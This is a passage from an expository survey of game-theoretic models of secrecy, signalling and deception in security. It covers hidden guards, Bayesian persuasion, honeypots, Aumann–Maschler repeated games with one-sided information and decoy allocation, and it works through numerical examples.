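The result changes if money does more good at a weak site. In the second row of the table, B is the same, but the chance of a successful attack on A falls faster with spending when A is weak.

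| Protecting a weak A is | Chance of success at A if weak | Chance of success at A if strong | Average loss, even split | Average loss, best split for each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harder on the margin | 0.8 − 0.2x | 0.4 − 0.4x | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| easier on the margin | 0.8 − 0.5x | 0.4 − 0.1x | 0.45 | 0.43 |

Powell finds that the same division holds in general. When more vulnerable sites are no easier to protect on the margin, the need for secrecy generally outweighs the need to protect the weak site, so the defender pools, allocating its resources the same way whatever it knows. When more vulnerable sites are easier to protect on the margin, the need to protect them may outweigh the need for secrecy.

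Suppose heavy spending at A signalled weakness and attracted attacks. The extra attacks would hurt a defender with a weak site more than one with a strong site, and the extra money would help the first no more than the second. So if heavy spending were worthwhile for the defender with the weak site, it would be even more worthwhile for the one with the strong site. Both would then spend heavily, and the spending would no longer signal weakness.

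Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) interpret pooling as a form of secrecy. It is an example of non-revealing play, because the attacker can observe all of the defender's spending and still learn nothing about how vulnerable A is.

### Showing or hiding the guards

A defender can also hide resources, for example by using plainclothes officers. Zhuang and Bier (2011), in *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation*, ask whether a first mover should disclose its allocation truthfully, lie about it or keep it secret. Guo, An and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, build on this work with a model in which the defender can randomise what it reveals. The defender's type is its number of guards. The defender may show any number up to the true one but cannot pretend to have more, since the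 guards it shows are real.

In one example, a police station protects districts A, B and C and is equally likely to have one or two patrol units. The attacker gains 12 from an unguarded A or B, 2 from an unguarded C, and nothing from a guarded district. The police lose whatever the attacker gains.

If the police disclose everything, they commit to a coverage and the attacker sees it. With one unit, the best coverage is (1/2, 1/2, 0), and the police's expected loss is 6. With two units, it is (7/8, 7/8, 1/4), and the attacker's expected gain is 1.5 in every district.

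Now suppose the police always show one unit and hide any second one, so the attacker can no longer tell how many they have. With two units, the police guard both A and B. The attacker therefore puts the probability of a guard in each at 3/4, the average of 1/2 on one-unit days and 1 on two-unit days. It expects to gain 3 in either district, compared with 2 in C, so it strikes A or B and always meets a guard on two-unit days. Secrecy reduces the police's loss on those days from 1.5 to zero, and their loss on one-unit days is still 6.

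The trick works only if the police have just one unit on enough days. If they have two units with probability p, the attacker expects 6(1 − p) from A or B. Once p exceeds 2/3, this is less than the 2 it could gain in C, and the police can no longer leave C unguarded.

Disclosure can also be better than secrecy. Suppose the police gain 8 by catching an attacker in C, with every other payoff unchanged. If the police reveal both units and commit to (7/8, 7/8, 1/4), the attacker is indifferent and, under the tie rule, strikes C. The police then get 8 × 1/4 − 2 × 3/4 = 0.5, while secrecy still yields zero.

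Guo and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games, every type of defender does at least as well with secrecy as with commitment. A defender who hides some guards can still use the coverage it would have announced. In a zero-sum game, that coverage guarantees the same payoff whatever the attacker does, so the attacker's uncertainty cannot hurt the defender. But if the possible numbers of guards are so close together that all types would protect the same targets, there is an equilibrium in which secrecy does no better than commitment. In games that are not zero-sum, secrecy may do much worse.

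Secrecy hides both the number of guards and the coverage from the attacker. Because the attacker cannot see the coverage, the defender loses the advantage of moving first publicly. That advantage does not exist in a zero-sum game, so secrecy is better for the defender there.

### Computing the secret equilibrium

Analyzing secrecy requires a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player responds optimally given its beliefs and the attacker updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. If the attacker sees a number of guards that no type of defender would show in equilibrium, Guo and colleagues assume it believes there are no hidden guards.

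A direct search would have to consider every set of targets the attacker might choose from after each signal. The search is manageable because the attacker always randomises over the targets it values most when they are unguarded, whether the top two, the top three or more, and because the smallest and largest possible numbers of guards limit the size of the set. In the police example, only {A, B} and {A, B, C} remain.

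Second, the search is limited to attackers who strike each target i in the chosen set with probability proportional to 1/(r_i − p_i), where r_i and p_i are the defender's payoffs with and without a guard. This makes a guard equally useful at every target in the set, so any coverage that keeps all the guards within the set is a best response. A mixed-integer program then searches for mutually consistent signals, coverages and beliefs. If it finds none, it allows each player to fall short of its best response by ε, and a binary search finds the smallest ε for which a solution exists.

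The method handled more than 100 targets within minutes and found an exact equilibrium in at least 98% of the random games in every setting.

Guo and colleagues compared secrecy with commitment in games with 20 targets and one to eight guards. They set each defender payoff to ω times the opposite of the attacker's payoff plus 1 − ω times a random number, so ω = 1 gives a zero-sum game. On average, secrecy was better for the defender than commitment when ω was above about 0.93. Defenders with unusually many or few guards gained most from secrecy, because the attacker was planning for something like an average defender. Secrecy also did clearly better than a Nash equilibrium in which the attacker knew the number of guards.

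Guo and colleagues suggest that this explains why real forces use both plainclothes officers and public patrols, since many security problems are close to zero-sum. But a threshold of 0.93 allows only small differences between the players, so the attacker's own costs could make commitment the better choice.

### Committing to a rule for messages

A defender can stay silent, reveal everything it knows, or reveal only part of it. Suppose a site is weak with probability 0.6. An attacker gains 1 by striking a weak site, loses 1 by striking a strong one, and gets nothing if it stays away. The defender loses 1 only if the attacker strikes a weak site. If the defender stays silent, the attacker expects to gain 0.2 from a strike, so it always attacks and the defender loses 0.6 on average. If the defender always reveals the truth, the attacker strikes only when the site is weak, and the defender still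 loses 0.6 on average.

Now suppose the defender commits to a rule for what it announces. If the site is strong, it always announces "protected". If the site is weak, it announces "protected" two-thirds of the time and "exposed" otherwise. The probability that the site is weak and the defender announces "protected" is 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, the same as the probability that the site is strong. An attacker who hears "protected" therefore expects to gain nothing by attacking and, under the tie rule, stays away. "Protected" is credible enough to deter the attacker because the defender sometimes admits that the site is weak. The attacker attacks only after hearing "exposed", so the defender's loss falls to 0.2.

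Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. Xu, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, combine it with the choice of a mixed strategy. The leader commits to both that strategy and a rule for sending messages, and the follower knows both. Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security*, had already studied such a defender, who privately knows the state of its security.

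Each message can be a recommended action, because the leader can merge any two messages that lead to the same response. Let z_l(i, j) be the probability that a leader of type l plays i and recommends j. With prior π_l and payoffs d_l for the leader and a_l for the follower, the leader maximises

Σ_l Σ_i Σ_j π_l d_l(i, j) z_l(i, j)

For each type, the z's are non-negative and add up to 1. The follower must also be willing to obey, so for every recommendation j and alternative t,

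Σ_l Σ_i π_l a_l(i, j) z_l(i, j) ≥ Σ_l Σ_i π_l a_l(i, t) z_l(i, j)

All of this is linear, so one linear program finds the best policy.

### Messages to followers of unknown type

Xu, Freeman and colleagues also study a leader with only one type who faces several follower types. The leader's private information is the action it has drawn from its mixed strategy. It gains from messages only if it can send different ones to different follower types. The leader may be able to observe the follower's type after acting, or it may have to ask the follower. *Commitment with Signaling under Double-sided Information Asymmetry* (2022) sets out the order of play when the leader asks: the leader announces its strategy and message rule, the follower reports a type, the leader sends a message based on its action and the report, and the follower responds.

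In the example by Xu, Freeman and colleagues, a large firm wants to keep a start-up out of the market. The start-up makes product 1 with probability 0.55 and product 2 with probability 0.45. The firm can put its only research team on either product or leave the team idle. A start-up that enters loses 1 if the team is working on its product. Otherwise it gains 2 if it makes product 1 and 1 if it makes product 2.

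Without messages, the team must work on product 1 with probability 2/3 to deter the first type and on product 2 with probability 1/2 to deter the second. The firm cannot do both, so it deters only the first type and succeeds with probability 0.55.

Suppose instead that the firm can observe the type before sending a message, and assigns the team to each product half the time. This deters the second type without any message. The firm tells the first type to stay out whenever the team is on product 1, and half the time when it is on product 2. A start-up that hears this believes the team is on product 1 with probability 2/3, so it stays out. The firm deters the first type 3/4 of the time and succeeds overall with probability 0.55 × 3/4 + 0.45 = 0.8625. (Xu, Freeman and colleagues print 0.875, which is the figure for equally likely types.)

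If the firm has to ask, the second type would claim to be the first in order to hear the more informative messages. A truth-telling constraint prevents this. For a true type l and any other type k, it requires

Σ_j Σ_i a_l(i, j) z_l(i, j) ≥ Σ_j max_t Σ_i a_l(i, t) z_k(i, j)

The right-hand side is what a liar gets by hearing the messages meant for type k and choosing its own best action after each one. In the example, the firm can meet the constraint by leaving the team idle with probability 1/11, putting it on product 1 with probability 6/11, and putting it on product 2 with probability 4/11. If a start-up reports the first type and hears "enter", it knows that nobody is working on product 1, but the team is equally likely to be idle or on product 2. The message therefore doesn't help a liar who makes product 2. With suitable messages, the firm deters the start-up with probability 0.78.

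Messages also make general games easier to solve. DOBSS needed whole-number variables because each attacker type had a single response. When the response can vary with the message, those variables are unnecessary. Security games are harder to solve because the number of possible postings grows quickly.

| Who has several types | General game, no messages | General game, with messages | Security game, with messages |
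|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | NP-hard | Polynomial time | NP-hard, even if each type cares about at most four targets |
| Leader | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time if the defender's best response is easy to compute |

When the defender has several types, it can use a separate coverage for each type and message. Multiplying each coverage by the probability of sending the message keeps the program linear. But when the attacker has several types, the messages to all of them must fit the same posting, which coverage alone does not describe.

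One easy case is fare evasion, where each passenger can either buy a ticket or ride without one from one particular station. *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* (Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2015) shows that a defender can do strictly better than the best ordinary commitment by revealing information about a target after the attacker has chosen it, which may make the attacker give up. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019) applies this kind of signalling to audits.

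Signalling has no value in a zero-sum game with several attacker types, because any information that helps the attacker hurts the defender. Hiding guards, by contrast, is most useful in zero-sum games.

### Attackers who watch for a long time

Whether a patient attacker eventually discovers what the defender is hiding depends on what the secret is. In the police example, an attacker who watches for a year may learn that A and B have a guard 3/4 of the time, but the attacker already assumed this when choosing a target. To do better, the attacker would have to know how many units are out on the day of the attack. A permanent weakness in a building is more exposed because the attacker can use what they learn at any later time. Pooling prevents the attacker from learning about the weakness by watching the allocation, but they could still learn about it from plans, insiders or earlier attacks.

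*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* distinguishes defences by how much an attack reveals about them. An attacker discovers a hidden pit by falling into it, but may never discover a hidden camera. Zhuang and colleagues extend the analysis to several periods, in which the attacker updates its beliefs after each signal and each attack. Hausken reports their finding that secrecy and deception can still make security cheaper.

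Attackers who see part of the actual posting on the day are harder to deal with. Xu, Jiang and colleagues study them in *Security Games with Information Leakage*. Suppose two guards protect four targets, and each target is guarded with probability 1/2. If the guards are always at either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, an attacker who sees a guard at target 1 knows that 3 and 4 are empty. If the defender instead chooses among all six pairs of targets with equal probability, the same sighting leaves each of the other targets with a 1/3 chance of having a guard. Xu (2018), in *Information as a Double-Edged Sword in Strategic Interactions*, develops this remedy by choosing the most random mixture of postings that gives the desired coverage.

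A defender who sends messages benefits from being observed for a long time, because the attacker has to know the rule by which the defender chooses them. Xu, Freeman and colleagues argue that the attacker can learn this rule when the game is played repeatedly, and that the defender keeps to it to protect its reputation. Guo and colleagues object that attackers rarely carry out enough surveillance to learn such rules in full.

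Even a small error in the attacker's estimate of the defender's signaling rule can matter. In the earlier example, the attacker will strike after a "protected" message if it thinks the defender sends that message at a weak site slightly more than two-thirds of the time. The defender can leave a margin for error by sending it at a weak site only half the time. After the message, the attacker then believes the site is weak with probability 3/7 and expects to lose 1/7 by striking, but the defender's average loss rises from 0.2 to 0.3. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies how to design signaling rules when receivers must infer them.

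### Decoys against attackers who make mistakes

In computer networks, a defender can use another one-shot deception, the honeypot, which is a decoy that looks like a real machine and traps whoever attacks it. In *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), the defender places a honeypot at random. The attacker knows the probability of each placement but not where the honeypot is, and it chooses targets by the quantal-response rule, so it makes some mistakes.

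Such an attacker undermines the tie rule, because it strikes equally attractive targets equally often, however high its λ. In the two-target game with coverage (3/4, 1/4), it strikes A and B half the time each, and the defender gets −1/2 instead of −1/4, no better than with maximin. Moving slightly away from the tie barely helps, because the odds that the attacker strikes one target rather than the other are exp(λ × the difference in its expected payoffs). At λ = 10, a defender who covers A with probability 0.74 still gets about −0.45. The best coverage of A is about 0.68, which gives the defender −0.34.

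Rahman and colleagues tested this on networks of 8 and 16 machines with real software vulnerabilities. Many machines were copies of each other, so ties arose naturally. A plan designed for quantal response beat the ordinary Stackelberg plan in all 144 comparisons, even when the defender had the wrong λ. The paper's headline gains of 46% to 175% are relative figures from a separate test with varied payoffs. In the main 16-machine game, the gain was only 0.03 to 0.49 points on a loss of about 77. With an older system for scoring vulnerabilities, the tied targets differed much more in value to the defender. The Stackelberg plan's predicted payoff was then −63.1 but its actual payoff was about −80, while the quantal response plan got −65.5 against an attacker with λ = 2.

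The researchers also tested the plan designed for λ = 2 against 18 attackers, most of whom followed other decision rules. It did better against twelve, about equally well against two, and slightly worse against four who concentrated on a single best target.

*From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) criticises earlier deception games, such as the Cyber Deception Game by Schlenker and colleagues, which plans for both rational and naive attackers, for using arbitrary payoffs with no link to standard vulnerability scores or financial losses. Rahman and colleagues partly address this criticism by basing target values on public vulnerability scores. They still had to choose the value of a captured attacker relative to one that escapes, and their plan's relative advantage rose from 77% to 175% as they increased that value.

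## The arms-control games of the 1960s: how much to reveal when play repeats

When the same two sides play repeatedly, every move by the informed player can reveal part of what it knows. An attacker who knows where the valuables are can use that knowledge at once, or hold back so that the defender doesn't learn it. In the 1960s Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns worked out how much the informed player should reveal when the game is zero-sum.

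### Research for the Geneva talks

Hart (2006), in *An interview with Robert Aumann*, traces the work to 1964, when Mathematica, a consulting firm in Princeton, started working for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. One of its projects concerned the disarmament talks with the Soviet Union in Geneva, and the team included Harsanyi, who was developing his theory of types. Aumann and Maschler noticed that the negotiators kept meeting, which suggested a repeated game. Neither side knew how many weapons the other had, so an American proposal might reveal something about the American arsenal that the Soviets could use in later rounds.

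The agency's problem was gradual disarmament. Aumann (1995) explains in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* that neither side knew what a given agreement would be worth to it, because that depended on the other side's arsenal and weapons technology. Between 1965 and 1968 the three researchers developed this into a general theory in reports to the agency. The reports circulated for years only as mimeographed copies before the book published them in 1995. Sorin recalls in his review of the book that he had to get his copy of the reports from a colleague in 1978. The committee for the 2005 Nobel Prize, which Aumann shared with Thomas Schelling, called the work the foundation of the theory of repeated games with incomplete information.

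In the basic model, only one player has private information. The game starts with Harsanyi's lottery, which draws that player's type, and each type has its own payoff matrix. The two players then play the drawn matrix repeatedly, each seeking a high long-run average payoff. After each round, both see what the other did, but the uninformed player doesn't see its own payoffs, which could reveal the type. Similarly, a firm might know which server an intruder copied but not whether the data mattered.

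### Two sites, only one of them valuable

Suppose one guard protects two sites, A and B, only one of which is valuable. If the attacker strikes the valuable site while the guard is at the other, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 1. Any other strike leaves both with 0. The attacker knows which site is valuable. The defender thinks A and B are equally likely to be the valuable one, and sees where each strike falls.

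If there is only one round, the attacker should strike the valuable site. The defender can do no better than guard each site half the time, so the attacker gains 1/2 on average. But if play repeats, the strike reveals which site is valuable. The defender then guards that site from the second round on, and the attacker gains nothing more.

Suppose the attacker ignores what it knows and tosses a coin before every strike to choose its target. Half its strikes hit the worthless site, but the defender learns nothing from them. Wherever the guard stands, the attacker can gain an average of 1/4 per round indefinitely.

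The same calculation works for any belief. Let p be the probability that the defender gives to A being the valuable site. If the attacker plays the same way whichever site is valuable, the two sides are in effect playing the average of the two matrices:

| | Guard at A | Guard at B |
|---|---|---|
| Strike A | 0 | p |
| Strike B | 1 − p | 0 |

By striking A with probability 1 − p and B with probability p, the attacker gains p(1 − p) wherever the guard is. By guarding A with probability p, the defender can hold the attacker to the same amount. This is the non-revealing value,

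u(p) = p(1 − p)

When p is 0.8, the attacker strikes A only a fifth of the time, even if A is the valuable site, because the guard is usually there.

This function is concave, so the average of u at two beliefs is never higher than u at the average belief. Any hint therefore lowers the attacker's payoff. If a hint moves the defender's belief from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, the attacker's non-revealing value falls from 0.25 to 0.16 in both cases. In the long run, the attacker should ignore what it knows and earn 1/4 per round.

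If only the defender knows which site is valuable, the answer is the opposite. Here p is the attacker's belief, and the defender's non-revealing value is −p(1 − p), so a defender who hides its knowledge loses 1/4 per round when p = 1/2. A defender who always guards the valuable site loses nothing, even though the attacker soon works out which site it is, because that site is never left unguarded.

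A defender that plays openly may still do best to guard the less valuable site some of the time. In the earlier example where one site is worth 3 and the other 1, a defender who always guards the site worth 3 loses 1 per round once the attacker notices. A defender who ignores its knowledge also loses 1, because each site is worth 2 on average and is unguarded half the time. The defender does best by guarding the site worth 3 for 3/4 of the time. The attacker will eventually learn which site is which, but it can gain only 3/4 per round on average at either.

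This contrast between attacker and defender holds whenever there are two sites, one guard and no gain from attacking a guarded site. If the sites have expected values w_A and w_B, the attacker's non-revealing gain is w_A w_B/(w_A + w_B), which is concave in those values. An informed attacker should therefore hide its information, while an informed defender should use the information it has.

### Splitting a belief

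In other games, the informed player does best by revealing part of its secret. Renault gives a standard example with two equally likely types, a and b. The informed player chooses a row and the uninformed player chooses a column. Each matrix entry is the amount the informed player gains and the uninformed player loses.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type a, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Type a, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
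| Type b, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Type b, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the informed player reveals its type, the uninformed player chooses Middle against a and Left against b, and loses nothing. If the informed player reveals nothing, the uninformed player chooses Right and is equally likely to lose 2 or gain 2, so its average loss is again zero.

But suppose the informed player draws one row at the start and then plays it forever. If its type is a, it picks Top with probability 3/4, and if its type is b, with probability 1/4. An opponent who sees Top believes that the type is a with probability

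(1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 3/4

At this belief, the uninformed player loses an average of 3 with Left, 4 × 1/4 = 1 with Middle, and 2 × 3/4 − 2 × 1/4 = 1 with Right, so it loses at least 1 on average whatever it chooses. By symmetry, the same is true if it sees Bottom. The uninformed player knows too little to choose safely between Left and Middle, and the average loss from Right is no longer zero because the row now tends to match the type.

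Aumann and Maschler's name for this technique is splitting. The informed player chooses a set of beliefs p_s, with weights λ_s, that average to the prior:

Σ_s λ_s p_s = p

If the type is k, it draws s with probability

λ_s p_s(k) / p(k)

where p(k) and p_s(k) are the probabilities of type k under the prior and under belief p_s. Multiplying by p(k) and adding over all types shows that it draws s with overall probability λ_s. By Bayes' rule, an opponent who learns s then gives type k the probability p_s(k), as intended. The informed player can produce any set of beliefs in this way, provided they average to the prior. In the example it splits 1/2 into 1/4 and 3/4.

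After drawing s, the informed player ignores its secret and, in every round, plays the strategy that is optimal in the average matrix for belief p_s. Even an opponent who works out s from this play learns nothing more, so the informed player gets at least u(p_s) per round. Averaged over s, this guarantee is Σ_s λ_s u(p_s), and the informed player chooses the split that maximizes this sum.

The result is the concave envelope of u, written cav u, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. With two types, its graph looks like a string pulled tight over the graph of u. In the example, u(p) is the smallest of 4p, 4(1 − p) and |4p − 2|. It has two peaks of height 1, at 1/4 and 3/4, and falls to 0 at 1/2. The string runs straight between the peaks, so cav u(1/2) = 1.

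| Game, with both types equally likely | Payoff from revealing nothing | Payoff from revealing everything | cav u(1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker knows the valuable site | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Defender knows the valuable site | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Renault's example | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Aumann and Maschler proved that cav u(p) is the value of the infinitely repeated game. The informed player has a strategy that secures this average payoff, up to an arbitrarily small error, in every game that is long enough, and the uninformed player has one that prevents the informed player from getting more. Splitting proves the informed player's half of the theorem.

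### Why the informed player cannot get more

For the other half, first take a game with a fixed number of rounds, T. To find an upper limit on its value, we can assume the uninformed player knows the opponent's strategy but not the opponent's type. After each round, the uninformed player updates its belief by Bayes' rule, then plays optimally in the average matrix for the new belief, p_t.

If the informed player's next move doesn't depend on its type, it gets at most u(p_t). To get more, it has to let the move depend on its type, which shifts the opponent's belief. Renault shows that the extra gain in any round is at most M times the expected change in the belief, where M is the largest absolute payoff and the change is the sum of the absolute changes in the types' probabilities.

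The believed probability of type k lies between 0 and 1, and its expected value after the next round equals its current value. As a result, the squares of its changes add up to at most p(k)(1 − p(k)) on average, where p(k) is its starting value. If it starts at 1/2, this limit is 1/4, enough for 25 changes of 0.1 or 2,500 changes of 0.01. Over T rounds, the average change per round is therefore at most of order 1/√T.

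The remaining part of the payoff, the average of u(p_t), cannot exceed cav u(p), because the beliefs average to the prior. If v_T(p) is the value per round of the game with T rounds, it follows that

cav u(p) ≤ v_T(p) ≤ cav u(p) + (M/√T) Σ_k √(p(k)(1 − p(k)))

As T grows, the last term goes to zero. An informed player who wants to earn more than u(p_t) must keep changing its opponent's belief, and it eventually runs out of information to reveal. Aumann told Hart the big insight was that "in the long run, you cannot use information without revealing it".

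### A defence that needs no beliefs

A real defender doesn't know the attacker's strategy, so it cannot calculate these beliefs. If it guesses the strategy, the attacker can exploit the guess by bluffing. Sorin describes a simple strategy that avoids this problem. The uninformed player plays an optimal strategy for the one-round game, then one for the two-round game, then one for the three-round game, and so on, ignoring all earlier play each time it starts a new game. The average payoff approaches cav u(p), the limit of v_T, whatever the opponent does.

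Aumann and Maschler also used a more direct method, based on a theorem David Blackwell published in 1956. The uninformed player keeps a separate score for each type, recording what it would have lost so far if that were the true type. It tries to keep all the scores below chosen limits at the same time.

In the two-site game, a defender who doesn't know which site is valuable needs two scores. One is the share of rounds in which the attacker has struck A while A had no guard, and the other is the same share for B. At even odds, the limit for both is 1/4. Before each round the defender applies these rules:

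- If neither score is above 1/4, it puts the guard anywhere.
- If only one score is above 1/4, it guards that site.
- If both are above 1/4, by e_A and e_B, it guards A with probability e_A/(e_A + e_B) and B otherwise.

Whatever the attacker does, the next round is expected to move the scores back towards their limits. By Blackwell's theorem, the expected distance between the pair of scores and the target region is at most 2/√T after T rounds. After 10,000 rounds, neither score should exceed 1/4 by more than 0.02 on average. One of the scores is the defender's true average loss, so the defender has held the attacker to about 1/4 without estimating which site is valuable.

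The limits change with the prior. To find them, the defender draws the tangent to cav u at the prior and reads off its height at the two ends, where one type is certain. If A is valuable with probability 0.8, the limits are 0.04 for A and 0.64 for B. The defender accepts heavy losses at B because B probably doesn't matter. Its expected loss is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, which equals u(0.8).

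In more complicated games, the uninformed player weights each type's payoff matrix by that type's excess and plays an optimal strategy for the weighted sum. If a player can force its average score to approach a set in this way, the set is called approachable. Renault uses the same theorem to prove that no-regret algorithms exist.

### How long the game has to be

The long-run average leaves out what the informed player can gain near the end. In the two-site game with T rounds, an informed attacker can choose its target by coin toss until the last round and then strike the valuable site, for an average of 1/4 + 1/(4T) per round. With two rounds the average is 3/8, and no strategy does better. For longer games, the general upper bound is 1/4 + 1/√T. The attacker's best average is therefore between 0.2525 and 0.35 over 100 rounds, and at most 0.26 over 10,000.

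A player can wait for the last round only if they know when it will come. Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, write that Aumann and Maschler studied the long-run average partly because players may not know how long the game will last.

In some games the informed player's extra gain really does shrink as slowly as 1/√T. Renault gives an example with these payoffs to the informed player:

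| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Type a, Top | 3 | −1 |
| Type a, Bottom | −3 | 1 |
| Type b, Top | 2 | −2 |
| Type b, Bottom | −2 | 2 |

Here u(p) is zero for every p, so the informed player's average gain per round approaches zero as the number of rounds T grows. Mertens and Zamir proved that √T × v_T(p) approaches the height of the standard normal curve at the point with a share p of the area to its left. At p = 1/2 this height is about 0.4, so the informed player gains about 0.04 per round over 100 rounds and about 0.004 per round over 10,000. Its total gain still rises from about 4 to about 40.

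### Computing the best split

The theorem describes the value but doesn't give an efficient way to find it. The informed player must choose both the beliefs and their weights, and the problem is non-convex because the two are multiplied together. The function u usually has no formula either, since each value u(p) comes from solving a linear program.

Gilpin and Sandholm (2008), in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*, avoid the difficulty by fixing a grid of beliefs in advance. Their method starts by rescaling the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and for a chosen error ε it takes these steps:

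1. Let C be 1/ε, rounded up, and list every belief whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/C.
2. Solve a linear program to find u at each belief on the list.
3. Solve one more linear program to find the weights on these beliefs that average to the prior and give the highest average of u.

The third step is linear because the beliefs are fixed and only the weights vary. A small change in a belief changes u only slightly, so a fine grid loses little accuracy. Gilpin and Sandholm state that the result is within ε of the true value. With four or more types the guarantee is weaker, because errors in several probabilities can add up, but a finer grid makes up for this.

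With an ε of 0.01, the method needs 101 linear programs for two types, 5,151 for three and about 4.6 million for five. It scales well with the number of actions but badly with the number of types. No method of this sort can be exact in general, because in some games the only optimal split involves irrational probabilities, which a linear program with rational data cannot produce.

The weights directly give the informed player's strategy. This player uses the splitting formula to draw one belief from the grid, then plays the average matrix for that belief from then on. The uninformed player follows Blackwell's method, solving at most one linear program per round. If both sides know how many rounds the game will last, other linear programs can find strategies for exactly that length.

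### Strikes that nobody sees, and secrets that expire

The attacker in the two-site game has to hide its knowledge because the defender sees every strike. If the defender never finds out where the strikes fall, the attacker can hit the valuable site every round without revealing anything, and it gains 1/2 each time. Aumann and Maschler extended their theorem to such cases, in which the uninformed player receives only a signal about each round. The value is still the concave envelope of u, but non-revealing play now includes any strategy that produces the same signals for every type, even if the types' moves differ. With such signals, the informed player's extra gain in finite games can shrink more slowly, at a rate of 1/T^(1/3).

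A secret is also worth more if it will soon be out of date. Suppose the valuables stay where they are after each round with probability α and otherwise move to the other site, and only the attacker knows where they are. If α is 1, they never move, and the attacker gets 1/4. If α is 1/2, the last strike says nothing about the next round, so the attacker can use its knowledge freely and gets 1/2. Renault reports that for α between 1/2 and 2/3 the value is

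α / (4α − 1)

which falls from 1/2 to 0.4. For secrets that last longer, the value is much harder to find. In 2018 Renault still listed the case of α = 0.9 as an open question.

Castellon Koltun and colleagues study players who care about something other than their average payoff, such as whether their successes exceed a certain frequency. They consider any objective that depends only on long-run behaviour, so that changing a finite number of rounds makes no difference. The most the informed player can guarantee is still cav u(p), where u is now the non-revealing value under the new objective, and it still needs to reveal information only once, at the start. Spreading out its disclosures would not help, because the uninformed player could wait for the last one before responding, and the delay would not affect the long-run result.

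The uninformed player is less secure under these objectives because they don't assign a payoff to each round, so it has no scores to track and can't use Blackwell's method. It can still hold the informed player to cav u(p) if it knows that player's strategy and can track its own belief. But Castellon Koltun and colleagues construct a game in which no single strategy does this against every strategy of the informed player. That game has no value, because the most the informed player can guarantee is less than the lowest payoff to which the uninformed player can be sure of holding it.

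### When both sides hold secrets

The theorem also assumes that the informed player knows its opponent's prior. But an attacker may know which site is valuable without knowing how strongly the defender already suspects that site. Sorin and Zamir showed in 1985 that this uncertainty alone can leave the infinitely repeated game without a value. Renault describes their example as lack of information on "one and a half" sides.

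In Geneva both sides had secrets. Aumann, Maschler and Stearns modelled this with two independent lotteries, which draw player 1's type from a prior p and player 2's type from a prior q. Each player learns only its own type, but player 1's payoffs depend on both. Let u(p, q) be the value of the game when neither player uses its secret. Player 1 wants to split p to raise its payoff, and player 2 wants to split q to lower it. The result can depend on which player responds to the other.

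Suppose player 2 knows player 1's strategy. Stearns devised a measure of how much information a strategy can ever reveal. Using this measure, player 2 can hide its own secret until it has drawn out almost everything that player 1 will disclose, and only then decide how much to reveal itself. The most that player 1 can guarantee is therefore

cav_p vex_q u(p, q)

where vex_q, the mirror image of cav, is the largest convex function of q that is nowhere above u. If player 1 can respond to player 2's strategy instead, the order is reversed, and the least that player 2 can hold player 1 to is

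vex_q cav_p u(p, q)

These two amounts are equal when only one side has a secret, but they can differ when both do. In an example by Mertens and Zamir, each player has two equally likely types and all payoffs are −1, 0 or 1. Player 1 can guarantee only −1/4 per round, while player 2 cannot guarantee keeping player 1's payoff below 0. Each side would benefit from waiting for the other to disclose first, and the infinitely repeated game has no value.

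A game with a fixed number of rounds always has a value, even when both players have secrets. Mertens and Zamir proved that this value approaches a limit as the number of rounds, T, grows, and that it differs from the limit by at most the order of 1/√T. But when the two guarantees differ, no pair of strategies secures that limit for both players in every sufficiently long game, so good play depends on how many rounds are left.

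## Hiding the true asset among decoys

In the repeated game with two sites, a defender who alone knew which site was valuable did best to guard it openly, because a guard there stopped every strike. Many defences only reduce the damage, and reinforcing the real target then has the drawback of showing the attacker where to go. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender who faces this problem and can put some of its resources into decoys.

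The game takes place on a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. Several nodes are candidate assets, and a random draw with known odds determines which one is real. Only the defender learns the result. At each step, the attacker moves along an edge while the defender reinforces one candidate, and each then sees what the other did. The defender wants to put as many resources as possible into the real asset before the attacker arrives. The game ends when the attacker reaches any candidate, real or not, or when time runs out.

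*Deceptive Path Planning* (2025) studies the reverse of this game, in which the attacker knows which of two goals is real and the defender divides its resources between them while watching the attacker's route.

### Beliefs that depend on strategies

The solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, as in the game with hidden patrol units. After every sequence of moves that can occur, each player's remaining strategy must be a best response to the other's, and the attacker's beliefs must follow from the defender's strategy by Bayes' rule.

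These conditions are circular, as Li, Langbort and Shamma (2017) point out for games of this kind in *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*. An attacker who sees the defender reinforce site A cannot interpret the move without knowing how often the defender would reinforce A if it were a decoy. The defender cannot decide how often to bluff without knowing how the attacker will interpret the move.

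The circularity does no harm when only one step is left, because there is no later belief to influence. Let b(k) be the attacker's belief that asset k is real, x_k(v) the probability that a defender whose real asset is k reinforces v, and r_k(u, v) that defender's payoff if the attacker makes move u. The defender maximises a number w subject to

Σ_v x_k(v) = 1 and x_k(v) ≥ 0, for every asset k

w ≤ Σ_k Σ_v b(k) x_k(v) r_k(u, v), for every move u

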